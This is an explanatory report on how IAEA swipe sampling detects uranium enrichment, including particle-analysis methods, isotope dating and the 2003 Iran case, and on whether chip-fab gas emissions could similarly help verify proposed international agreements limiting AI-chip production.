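# Environmental Sampling at Uranium Enrichment Sites and the Chemical Emissions of Chip Fabs

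## What the two kinds of plant make and why inspectors look for traces

Environmental sampling means collecting dust, air, water, soil or vegetation to find traces of an activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, uses it to look for nuclear work that a state has not declared. To take a swipe sample, an inspector wipes a clean cloth over a wall, pipe or desk, and a laboratory then searches the dust for microscopic particles of uranium. The method is especially important for uranium enrichment plants, which can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

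Chip factories, or fabs, also leave traces, because some of the fluorinated gases they use escape into the air. Monitoring stations already measure these gases across whole regions. In the last few years, researchers worried about advanced artificial intelligence have drafted international agreements that would track or cap the production of AI chips. The parties to such an agreement would need a way to check each other's fabs, and chemical emissions might help, much as uranium dust has helped the IAEA. How far the comparison holds depends first on what each plant does to its material.

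### Enriching uranium

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and atoms with different numbers of neutrons are different isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising its share. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

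Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. The plant uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas at about 56 °C. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. A molecule with uranium-235 weighs 349 atomic mass units and one with uranium-238 weighs 352, a difference of less than one per cent.

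A gas centrifuge uses that small difference to separate the molecules. A tall, thin cylinder spins in a vacuum so fast that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The gas also circulates slowly up and down the cylinder, which increases the separation along its length. A scoop near one end draws off the enriched gas, and another near the opposite end draws off the depleted gas. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands of them together in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back.

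The quantities follow from simple bookkeeping, because all the uranium-235 that enters must leave again. If F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product, and x stands for the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product or the leftover "tails", then

F / P = (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails).

With natural uranium as feed and tails at 0.25 per cent, a kilogram of 4 per cent uranium takes about 8 kilograms of feed, and a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 195. Measured in separative work, the industry's usual measure, roughly three-quarters of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent goes into reaching the first 4 per cent. By that stage, the number of uranium-238 atoms for each atom of uranium-235 has fallen from about 140 to 24.

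Enrichment is hard to police because, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium. Inspectors therefore learn little from the presence of centrifuges and need to know what level of enrichment they have reached. A particle of escaped uranium can show this because it preserves the isotopic mix of the gas it came from.

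### Building circuits on silicon

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds transistors and then wiring on it in layers. It makes most layers with the same short cycle of deposition, patterning and etching. In deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface and leave a thin film of a material such as silicon oxide or tungsten. In patterning, a machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist and projects an image of the circuit onto it, and a liquid developer then washes away the resist wherever the design calls for a gap in the film. Etching removes the exposed film. A plasma, which is a gas so energised that its molecules break apart, supplies reactive fluorine or chlorine atoms, and these combine with the film to form gases that a pump removes. The fab then strips the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and begins again. Between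 cycles, other tools polish the surface flat or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

An advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over two to three months. The machines need cleaning as well as the wafers. Deposition coats the chamber walls along with the wafer, and flakes of that coating would ruin later wafers, so operators regularly run a fluorine plasma through the empty chamber.

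Leading-edge fabs make the most advanced chips, including those for AI. Most of them print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Older fabs run much the same cycle with longer wavelengths, fewer layers and larger features.

A plant's effluent is the gas, liquid or particles it releases. Effluent counts as a signature only if it is a measurable trace that points to a particular activity. The uranium that escapes from a centrifuge plant is a sample of the controlled material itself, so its isotopes are very informative. The fluorinated gas that escapes from a fab is left over from etching and chamber cleaning. It does not end up in the chip, and fabs use the same gases to make AI processors and phone memory.

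A uranium particle can lie in a crack for years after the work that produced it, but wind disperses a fab's gas plume within hours or days. An unusually high gas reading close to a fab therefore reflects recent operation.

### Three tasks for a verifier

A verifier may want to find an undeclared plant, confirm that a known plant has shut down, or check the output of a declared plant. A trace that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another, so grouping them all as "monitoring" can be misleading.

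Finding an undeclared plant is hard because the verifier does not know where to look. The plant's signature must stand out from every innocent source in the region, and a clean result means little unless the verifier knows how large a plant the method would have missed. The IAEA's inspection system originally concentrated on declared sites and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite the inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules considerably. Traces have still rarely prompted an investigation. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the IAEA had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

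Sampling mostly comes at the next stage. A tip may be disinformation and a satellite photograph may have an innocent explanation, so the IAEA needs firmer evidence before it accuses a state. Under the Additional Protocols, which many states have added to their basic safeguards agreements, inspectors can demand access to places outside the declared sites and take swipes there. Inspectors took the best-known swipes in Iran in 2003, before it had signed its protocol, some of them with its permission.

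The one precedent for detection without a tip is the network that monitors for nuclear tests. It has about 300 stations, some of which collect particles from the air, and analysts use the readings to work out where the explosion happened. But a nuclear explosion is violent enough to detect from far away, while a working centrifuge plant leaks very little.

Confirming that a plant is shut is a narrower problem, because the location is known, the verifier can take a baseline while the plant still runs, and readings should fall to the ordinary background after it closes. Residue can spoil this comparison, since old uranium dust in a closed enrichment hall doesn't show whether the hall was running last week. At a fab, partial closure is the more likely difficulty, because an owner who stops making AI chips but keeps making chips for cars will keep releasing the same gases.

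Checking a declared plant's output means checking its grade or quantity. At an enrichment plant the grade can be enough, since a plant that has declared 5 per cent enrichment should not contain fresh particles enriched to 60 per cent. A fab's owner would instead declare how many wafers it makes a month and which chips they carry. To test that figure against emissions, a verifier would need to know how much gas each wafer takes and how much of that gas the plant's abatement equipment destroys or captures before release. Even at nuclear plants, the IAEA does not rely on stray traces to check declared output. At declared sites, Baker explains, inspectors check the operator's accounts by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples of the material to laboratories, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

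### Why an AI agreement might cover fabs

Fabs are included because they make the chips used to train AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas or software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the most detailed draft agreement to limit AI training. It builds on the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI developed with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors,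 worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

A register of existing chips soon loses its value if fabs can ship new ones outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip enters the monitored system, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins. A fab can also produce chips for many years, while an AI chip, as Scher and colleagues note, has a useful life of only a few. They are particularly concerned about a state that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry under it and then withdraws.

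The industry is concentrated enough to make all this look practicable. Scher and colleagues credit Taiwan's TSMC with around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and think it likely that only two or three of its plants support the process behind most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, counted fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, refer to dozens of highly advanced fabs. These figures probably measure different things, but a verifier would have to choose among them. The draft agreement defines "advanced computer chips" as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the output of many plants that have never made an AI chip.

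### What the proposals would do

Article VI of the draft agreement touches on all three tasks. It provides for monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and covers both processors and high-bandwidth memory. One stated aim is to prevent anyone from establishing an unmonitored supply chain, which amounts to a duty to find undeclared plants. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips must halt, and the agreement's technical body oversees the decommissioning or conversion of any monitored plant. The governing council may also limit the number of AI chips made each year, which would require someone to check output. The draft leaves the details of how to do all this to an annex that does not yet exist.

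Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet monitors watched the gates of former missile plants for up to thirteen years and could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. They concede that chips are harder, because an inspector can recognise a missile from the outside but cannot tell a chip's function that way. They think a closer look would suffice, since current AI chips have unusually large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gas from a fab's exhaust stack has no comparable feature that would distinguish AI chips from others.

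Barnett and colleagues separately rate how ready the technology is for each of the three fab tasks. They rate watching for the construction of new fabs "high", meaning there are no technological hurdles. Verifying that a fab has shut is also rated "high", and they mention satellite imagery and electricity monitoring for this task. They rate surveillance and inspection of working fabs "medium". They also assess a plan for a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which they claim rival states could easily verify independently.

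That claim seems hasty. A fab's clean rooms need filtered air at a steady temperature day and night, and an owner who hopes to restart will keep the air flowing, so an idle fab still draws a good deal of power. Its roof also looks much the same in satellite photographs. The use of etching gas is more closely tied to production, because a fab has little need for the gas without wafers to process. Shutdowns are therefore a natural place to look for anything chemical monitoring could add to the methods already on the list.

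The most concrete ideas about estimating output come from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors inside a fab could look for EUV machines, which would show what class of chip the plant can make. They could then use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on how many chips it can make. Both measure capacity, so a plant running at a third of its limit would look the same as one running at full capacity. A plant without EUV machines may still make fairly advanced chips, as the Chinese company SMIC has done with the older generation of equipment. For plants that inspectors can't enter, the paper's summary proposes remote sensing of visual and thermal signatures, but the discussion that follows covers only data centres.

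Scher and Thiergart would put people and cameras in fabs, audit inventories and interview employees to confirm that each plant has the capacity it claims and secretly ships nothing out. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, but Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, later rated it "medium". Both papers present their grades only as rough estimates. The same few people recur across these papers (Barnett is also one of Wasil's co-authors), so the papers' agreement on other points is weaker confirmation than it looks. To find unregistered fabs, Scher and Thiergart would rely on satellites, human sources and whistleblowers. They also consider tracking the raw materials of chipmaking but doubt that these are specific enough to AI to justify the effort, and the same doubt applies to the gases.

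Some proposals would not send inspectors into the plant. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the countries that host advanced chipmaking negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Each country would then hold its own AI hardware makers to common requirements, and the hardware would report its use to the agency.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including most of those above, and counted six that would track chip production in some form, three that would inspect fabs and two that would cap output. A separate table lists methods for detecting hidden computing capacity: satellites and aircraft, power monitoring, geophysical sensing, signals intelligence, and various human sources. The table leaves out chemical monitoring, which is understandable because these methods are meant to find data centres, which give off heat but do no chemical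 processing. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab able to make frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity required, and will probably remain infeasible in the coming years. They expect this obstacle to weaken if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough.

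## How uranium particles are collected and read

Operators of a centrifuge plant try hard to keep their gas inside the pipes because it is valuable and corrosive. The centrifuges run well below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak tends to let air in rather than gas out. Some uranium still escapes, mostly when workers connect and disconnect cylinders or open equipment for repair. Environmental sampling is based on the premise that every process loses a little material, however tight the plant. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* states this premise for the European Commission's own laboratory.

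### From gas to dust

Uranium hexafluoride reacts as soon as it meets the moisture in ordinary air:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF.

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) disperses as a gas, while the uranyl fluoride (UO2F2) is a solid and settles as fine dust. The reaction replaces some of the fluorine with oxygen but doesn't change the uranium nuclei, so if the uranium in the original gas was 4 per cent uranium-235, the uranium in the dust is too.

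Kips, Kristo and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of Uranium Oxyfluoride Particles for Nuclear Safeguards*, studied particles that a Belgian laboratory had made by releasing UF6 into a closed volume of air. Most had formed clumps, ranging from less than one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) to two or three micrometres across. In related experiments, Kips, Leenaers and colleagues varied the humidity and found that the particles' shape changed. For a long time, chemists knew the intermediate steps of UF6's reaction with moisture in the air only from calculation. Salvador, Richards and colleagues, in *Determination of intermediates and products of the uranyl aerosol formation*, have since used a mass spectrometer to identify some of the short-lived compounds. Inspectors don't need these details, because the uranium's isotopic composition stays the same whichever steps the reaction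 takes.

Uranium from ore or finished reactor fuel normally contains no fluorine, so a particle with fluorine in it probably began as UF6. Fluorine does not prove enrichment, because the conversion plants that make UF6 produce the same dust. Particles can also lose their fluorine with age, so one without it may still have begun as UF6.

### Iraq in 1991

The IAEA learned the value of such dust in Iraq. After the Gulf War, its inspectors had a Security Council mandate to enter any suspected nuclear site, but Iraq used the month or so before they arrived to remove much of the incriminating equipment and invent explanations for the rest. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) recounts that the inspectors could not do their usual accounting at one bombed site, so they wiped cotton cloths over what was left. The dust contained uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched.

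The most telling find was highly depleted uranium. David Donohue, who ran the IAEA's clean laboratory, writes in *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) that some uranium contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. This method uses a calutron, which fires a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field that bends the lighter ions more sharply into a separate collector. A single pass separates the isotopes far more completely than a pass through a centrifuge, so the leftover uranium-238 is purer. No country was known to still use the method. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose its enrichment programme. Other samples showed that Iraq had made very small quantities of plutonium and that its uranium came from three different ore bodies.

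Iraq was a favourable case, though. Calutrons spread far more dust than centrifuges do, because much of the uranium fed into them ends up on their walls and workers have to open the machines to clean them. Few states would accept the inspection terms imposed on Iraq after it lost the war, either. The laboratory work was harder than the fieldwork. Donohue and Zeisler (1992), in *Analyses effectuées en 1991 à Seibersdorf d'échantillons prélevés en Iraq*, explain that many samples were building materials or came from the surroundings, and that chemists had to adapt or invent methods for them. Donohue later told Reuters that the clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, grew out of those inspections. The IAEA made environmental sampling a regular part of its inspections in 1996.

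### Taking the swipe

Samples of soil, water or vegetation usually come from some distance away from the plant, where the traces are much diluted. Indoors, dust gathers close to the process that released it, and a cloth used to wipe it up is easier to carry than a kilogram of soil. Before inspections resumed in Iraq in 2002, Dawn reported that inspectors would pay special attention to ventilation systems, where particles tend to collect. In his interview with Dixit, the head of the IAEA laboratory compared a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where some speck always remains after cleaning.

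The standard kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths, each 10 centimetres square, and zip-lock bags. Technicians pack it in a room with heavily filtered air and check that the cloths are free of uranium before sending out the kit. An inspector opens the kit only at the spot to be sampled, wipes a surface, seals the cloth in a bag and puts that bag inside another.

Most of these precautions guard against contamination from the inspectors themselves. A person who visited an enrichment plant last week could carry a particle on a sleeve into a building that has never held uranium. *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, Wagman's 2022 account for the IAEA, explains that inspectors therefore swipe their own clothes before they start, to record what they have brought with them. They then work in pairs, with one handling the dirty cloths and the other looking after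 the equipment. They keep the kits and samples under their control throughout, which also makes tampering harder.

Inspectors take several swipes at each location. If one laboratory reports HEU, a second can examine another cloth from the same place. If the laboratories disagree, the IAEA can turn to an archived sample or send inspectors back for more samples.

### From Seibersdorf to the outside laboratories

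At Seibersdorf, staff replace each label with a code that conceals the country and site. They screen the sample for gamma rays without taking it out of its bag, and use X-rays to detect amounts of uranium below a microgram. They use the results to decide how to handle the sample safely and which analyses are worth doing. IAEA analysts then assign the sample to at least two laboratories. They mix clean cloths and cloths with a known amount of added material among the real samples to identify laboratories that contaminate samples or miss uranium.

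In 2021, by Wagman's figures, the IAEA collected over 470 environmental samples, and 16 external laboratories analysed about 80 per cent of them. UKNNL (2026), Britain's national nuclear laboratory, says the country's two accredited laboratories are its own at Preston and the one at AWE Aldermaston, where Britain makes its warheads. The IAEA relies on member states for this work, and some of them have strong views about the countries under inspection. Coded labels, duplicates and blind controls guard against bias.

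Laboratory capacity is a more practical problem. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, report that the number of samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year in a decade, while the network barely grew. At least two laboratories analyze each sample, so 600 samples require at least 1,200 detailed analyses. The Joint Research Centre puts the maximum for its particle laboratory in Karlsruhe at about 100 a year. A sample now takes a month longer to process than in 2019, and a new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify. Even for high-priority samples from Iraq, where inspections resumed in late November 2002, the IAEA did not expect its first results until late January.

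### Averages and single particles

A laboratory can analyse the whole swipe at once or pick out particles one at a time. For bulk analysis, chemists burn or dissolve the entire swipe and add a known amount of a tracer isotope. They separate the uranium and plutonium chemically and measure the isotopes in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts ions by weight. Comparing the tracer's signal with the others gives the quantity and average isotopic composition of each element on the swipe. Bulk analysis takes three to four weeks per sample. It can detect picograms (trillionths of a gram) to nanograms of uranium, including uranium in dust too fine to isolate.

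The drawback of averaging is that it can hide a few highly enriched particles. Suppose a cloth from a plant that makes 4 per cent reactor fuel carries 10,000 particles of its declared product and ten particles of 90 per cent uranium, all the same size. The average would be 4.09 per cent, which would raise no suspicion. Unequal sizes can make enriched particles even harder to detect, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter. One grain of natural uranium 10 micrometres across contains as much uranium as a thousand grains of 1 micrometre, and could easily mask a few enriched ones.

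Particle analysis would show the ten as a separate group if the laboratory examined enough of the dust. If it measured a fifth of the particles at random, it would find two of the ten on average, which might be too few. In the IAEA's *Keys to the Nuclear File* (2002), Donohue said that analysts base no final conclusion on a single particle and would expect to see more than five if someone had really worked with uranium or plutonium at the site. Laboratories therefore need to search the dust for the interesting particles instead of choosing at random, and they have two established ways to do this.

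The older method is fission-track thermal ionisation mass spectrometry (FT-TIMS). Analysts lay the particles against a plastic film and expose them to neutrons, usually in a research reactor. Some of the uranium-235 atoms split, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic. A chemical bath enlarges the tracks until they are visible under a microscope, where a dense cluster marks a particle with plenty of uranium-235. A technician lifts that particle onto a thin metal filament and heats it until its atoms come off as ions. A magnet bends the paths of lighter ions more than those of heavier ones, so detectors can count each isotope. The measurement is very accurate, but Bradley, Spano and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of solid uranium particulates on cotton swipes*, report that isolating and measuring the particles takes weeks or months. The search also favours enriched particles, which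 are usually what an inspector wants, but depleted uranium of the kind that exposed Iraq's calutrons would leave few tracks.

Large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometry (LG-SIMS) finds and measures uranium particles without a reactor. A small vacuum device sucks dust off the cloth and throws it onto a polished disc, usually of carbon. A beam of oxygen ions then sweeps across the disc and knocks atoms out of whatever it hits. Some of these come off as ions, which a mass spectrometer sorts to map uranium-235 and uranium-238 separately. Each bright spot is a particle, and the ratio between the two maps gives its approximate enrichment. The operator can then return to the most interesting particles with a finer beam and measure all their uranium isotopes at once. The Joint Research Centre can complete both the search and these measurements within 24 hours. The review *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral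 Imaging of Metals and Alloys* describes a test on a mixture of enrichments in which the automatic search located around 2,200 uranium particles.

"Large geometry" refers to the size of the instrument. A larger magnet and a longer flight path separate ions of nearly equal weight without losing too many of them. This matters because the vacuum device collects ordinary dust along with the uranium, and a lead atom joined to an aluminium atom weighs almost the same as uranium-235. *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards* (Poths, Sangely and Siegmund, 2014) reports that the IAEA received its first such instrument in 2010 and became much better at finding rare particles in a sample. The IAEA installed a newer one in 2022.

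Both methods have to move particles off the cloth first, and some can be lost in the process. Bradley and colleagues tried to avoid this with a probe that presses on the cloth, dissolves a particle where it lies and sends the liquid straight to a mass spectrometer. They analysed 100 particles, and for the uranyl fluoride the average ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 was within 0.05 per cent of the reference value. However, their example particles weighed 5 and 9 nanograms, more than a thousand times as much as a typical one-micrometre particle, and particles had to be located before the probe could sample them.

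Benjamin Manard, one of Bradley's co-authors, has also worked on a faster method with colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles* (Chasse, 2025) reports their account of an instrument that measures thousands of particles within minutes. It can separate groups whose uranium-235 ratios differ by around a factor of ten, so a laboratory could use it to choose which samples to analyse with slower methods. It could not distinguish uranium enriched to 4 per cent from uranium enriched to 6 per cent, which may be the difference between a declared product and a violation. For now, laboratories use the two established methods for routine analysis.

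### Counting the atoms

A uranium particle too small to see can hold enough material for an accurate measurement. A sphere of uranium oxide (U3O8) 1 micrometre across has a volume of about 0.52 cubic micrometres and, at 8.3 grams per cubic centimetre, weighs a little over 4 picograms. About 85 per cent of that weight is uranium, or roughly 9 billion atoms. If the uranium is natural, 0.72 per cent of those atoms, or some 67 million, are uranium-235. A uranyl fluoride particle of the same size is less dense and holds around 6.5 billion uranium atoms.

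No instrument counts every atom in a particle, but if one in a hundred reaches the detector, the laboratory records about 670,000 atoms of uranium-235. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, here about 820 atoms, or 0.12 per cent. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent has more than five times the proportion of uranium-235 found in natural uranium, so the two are easy to tell apart. The IAEA gives its detection limit as less than a picogram (a trillionth of a gram). An oxide sphere containing a picogram of uranium is about 0.65 micrometres wide.

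### What the rarer isotopes add

Two isotopes scarcer than uranium-235 can show something of the uranium's history.

Uranium-234 makes up only about 0.0055 per cent of natural uranium. It comes from the decay of uranium-238, and its share varies slightly from one ore to another, partly because groundwater dissolves it more readily. Enrichment concentrates it even faster than uranium-235 because it is lighter. By the time uranium-235 has reached 90 per cent, uranium-234 has typically reached about 1 per cent. An analyst can calculate how much uranium-234 the declared feed and cascade should yield and compare the result with the amount measured in the particle. If the two don't match, the operator may have used a different feed or process.

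Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature. It forms in a reactor when a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron without splitting. A particle with a measurable amount of it therefore contains uranium that was recovered from spent fuel and then used as feed or allowed to mix with fresh material. Some countries have enriched a lot of recovered uranium and others hardly any, so uranium-236 can help narrow down where a particle came from.

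These measurements are harder. The one-micrometre oxide particle, if natural, has about half a million atoms of uranium-234. If the detector again catches one in a hundred, the count is about 5,000 and the random error is 1.4 per cent. Uranium-236 is also hard to measure because a uranium-235 atom that picks up a hydrogen atom in the instrument has almost exactly the same weight. Laboratories correct for this by checking how often uranium-238 picks up hydrogen. *Comparison of AMS, TIMS and SIMS techniques for determining uranium isotope ratios* tested the two established methods and a third, accelerator mass spectrometry, on particles of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. The accelerator measured the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 to within 10 per cent of the true value, and the established methods to within 5 per cent. This is accurate enough to rule out some sources, but not to distinguish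 conclusively between similar ones.

### What a particle leaves open

Particles do not show how much uranium a plant has processed. One gram of uranium could make more than 200 billion particles of the size in the example, so twenty of them on a cloth could come from a laboratory experiment or from years of production. Finding more dust may only mean that the operator was less careful.

Finding a uranium particle at a site does not establish who enriched it, because dust travels on second-hand equipment, packaging and clothes. The particle's isotopes may fit one country's product better than another's, but that helps only if the analyst has something to compare them with. The highly enriched uranium particles from Natanz and Kalaye Electric in Iran raised this difficulty.

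When a particle landed is also uncertain in most cases, because its isotopic composition does not show this. The amount of fluorine in a particle once seemed a possible indicator of its age, which Kips, Pidduck and colleagues (2009) investigated in *Determination of fluorine in uranium oxyfluoride particles*. Fluorine is awkward to measure, however. In the 2011 experiments, its signal rose sharply at the start of each analysis, including when Kips and colleagues returned to a particle they had already measured. They suspected that the ion beam was affecting the surface.

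Radioactive decay is a steadier clock. Uranium-234 slowly turns into thorium-230, with a half-life of about 245,600 years. When a plant purifies uranium it removes the thorium, which then builds up again from zero. For any age that matters to an inspector,

age = (thorium-230 atoms / uranium-234 atoms) / 0.000002822,

where the last number is the fraction of uranium-234 that decays each year. In practice the laboratory also has to correct for the different rates at which its instrument ionises thorium and uranium.

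Dating is difficult because there are so few thorium-230 atoms to count. After ten years, the natural particle in the example would contain about 14. A particle of the same size enriched to 90 per cent would contain about 2,600, because it has far more uranium-234. Dating therefore works best on the highly enriched particles that worry inspectors most. In *Advances in age-dating of individual uranium particles*, Szakal and colleagues (2019) dated younger, smaller and less enriched particles than anyone had before.

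The most thorough test so far is reported in *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators* (Groopman, Williamson and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory purified a batch of 63 per cent enriched uranium in September 2021 and made it into particles, and the team measured 91 of these over the next three and a half years. The measured ages rose in step with the real ones but were about two and a half months too high throughout, because the uranium was already 32 years old when it was purified and 0.7 per cent of its thorium remained. Stray counts also matter when there are so few thorium atoms. With three counts and an expected background of two, the textbook method gives one plus or minus 2.2, a range that includes impossible negative ages, so the team used statistics designed for very small counts. Adding up the counts from several particles can give a firmer date, but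 this makes sense only if all the particles came from the same batch.

Even a perfect measurement gives the date of the uranium's last purification, which may be long before the particle reached the surface where an inspector found it. For a UF6 leak, that date could be close to the date of the leak, because thorium fluoride stays solid when UF6 turns to gas, so the escaping gas should carry very little old thorium. But the dust may then have lain in another building for years before it came in on a machine or a shoe.

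A state that has enriched uranium recently may claim that the dust is old contamination. An old measured age would not fully settle the matter, because leftover thorium makes a particle look older than it is. A young age is much harder to explain away. If a plant supposedly shut down ten years ago but several particles on its equipment date from the last two years, either the plant has run since then or someone has brought in newer material.

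## What the samples from Iran proved and left open

In 2003, IAEA inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium at an enrichment plant in Natanz that had not yet started up and at a Tehran workshop where, according to Iran, nobody had ever used uranium. Iran blamed contaminated centrifuge parts bought abroad. Two years later the IAEA largely accepted this explanation for the highly enriched particles, but by then Iran had admitted to secret enrichment tests of its own, which justified the suspicion the particles had raised.

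### What led inspectors to the two sites

Media reports in August 2002 described a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003), the first of several reports under that title, recounts what followed. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked Iran's vice-president about the two sites in September. They planned a visit for October, but it did not take place until 21 February 2003. By then Washington had publicly confirmed that both sites existed, according to Arms Control Today.

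During the visit, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz: a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already in place, and a commercial plant for over 50,000. Iran said its engineers had developed the machines through modelling and simulation and had never tested them with nuclear material.

ElBaradei's team also asked about the Kalaye Electric Company, because public reports had linked its workshop in Tehran to enrichment. Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied that anyone had used uranium there. A workshop that only makes parts is not a nuclear facility under Iran's safeguards agreement, so Iran did not have to declare it. The IAEA asked to visit and take samples anyway, citing Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran at first declined, arguing that only an Additional Protocol would require it to agree.

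Iran then granted access to the Kalaye site in stages. In March, it let inspectors into part of the site but kept one building shut, saying it was used for storage and that no keys were available. Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May, but Iran did not let them take samples, and it refused again in July. They took swipe samples during a visit on 9–12 August, five months after they first entered the site.

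By then Iran had substantially altered the premises, saying it was turning a storage area into a laboratory. The IAEA warned in its August 2003 report that the changes might affect the accuracy of the sampling, and said in its November 2004 report that Iran had renovated part of the workshop to prevent anyone from detecting the use of nuclear material. Iran had also moved the equipment to another site in Tehran, so inspectors never saw or sampled the machines where they had run.

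The August swipes still picked up enriched uranium, so the renovation had not worked. But it did destroy information about where each machine had stood, which would have helped the IAEA later when it tried to explain the particles.

### Enriched uranium in a plant that had not started

Natanz was easier to sample, since Iran had declared it and cooperated there. Between March and June 2003, inspectors took baseline samples throughout the pilot plant. Such samples show what is on the surfaces before a plant receives nuclear material, so that inspectors can recognise anything that appears later. These should have contained no nuclear material beyond the ordinary traces of uranium in soil and dust.

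On 11 June, the IAEA told Iran that samples from the plant's chemical traps contained HEU particles. These traps catch stray process gas before it reaches the vacuum pumps. Iran did not feed UF6 into a centrifuge there until 25 June. It insisted that no nuclear material had entered the plant before the baseline sampling, which would mean the particles had arrived on something else.

Further samples contained at least two types of HEU, and the dust on the centrifuge casings differed from one casing to another. The IAEA asked Iran whether the casings had different manufacturing histories and took more samples from parts that Iran described as imported and parts that it described as domestic.

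Results from Kalaye followed on 16 September. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, the workshop contained particles of both HEU and low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20 per cent. Neither matched anything in Iran's declared inventory. Iran could argue that the uranium at Natanz had come in with new equipment, but it had denied for seven months that its staff had used any uranium at Kalaye.

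In February, Iran had described the programme as home-grown and only five years old. In August, after the Natanz results, it attributed the HEU to imported centrifuge parts, which meant admitting that it had bought components abroad. It also said that the programme dated from 1985 and that a foreign intermediary had supplied centrifuge drawings around 1987.

### What Iran admitted about its own tests

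Besides the swipes, Iran faced pressure from the findings of the IAEA's centrifuge experts. In June, they had concluded that nobody could reach the level of technology at Natanz without testing machines with UF6. They also recognised the centrifuges as an early European design.

Iran had also imported about a tonne of natural UF6 in 1991 without reporting it. When inspectors examined the cylinders in March 2003, 1.9 kilograms of the gas were missing. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer storage temperatures of up to 55 °C.

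On 12 September, the IAEA's Board of Governors gave Iran until the end of October to make a full declaration. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. It also admitted to a laser enrichment programme and to separating a small amount of plutonium. Soon afterwards, Iran said that the missing 1.9 kilograms had gone into the centrifuge tests, and that the highest enrichment it had reached was 1.2 per cent. Because Kalaye had been suitable for separating isotopes on a pilot scale, Iran should have declared it as a nuclear facility.

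It is hard to say how much environmental sampling contributed to this. The Kalaye results reached Iran five weeks before its letter and directly contradicted what it had said about the workshop. But Iran was also under pressure from the experts' findings, the missing gas and the Board's deadline, and it might have conceded without the swipe samples.

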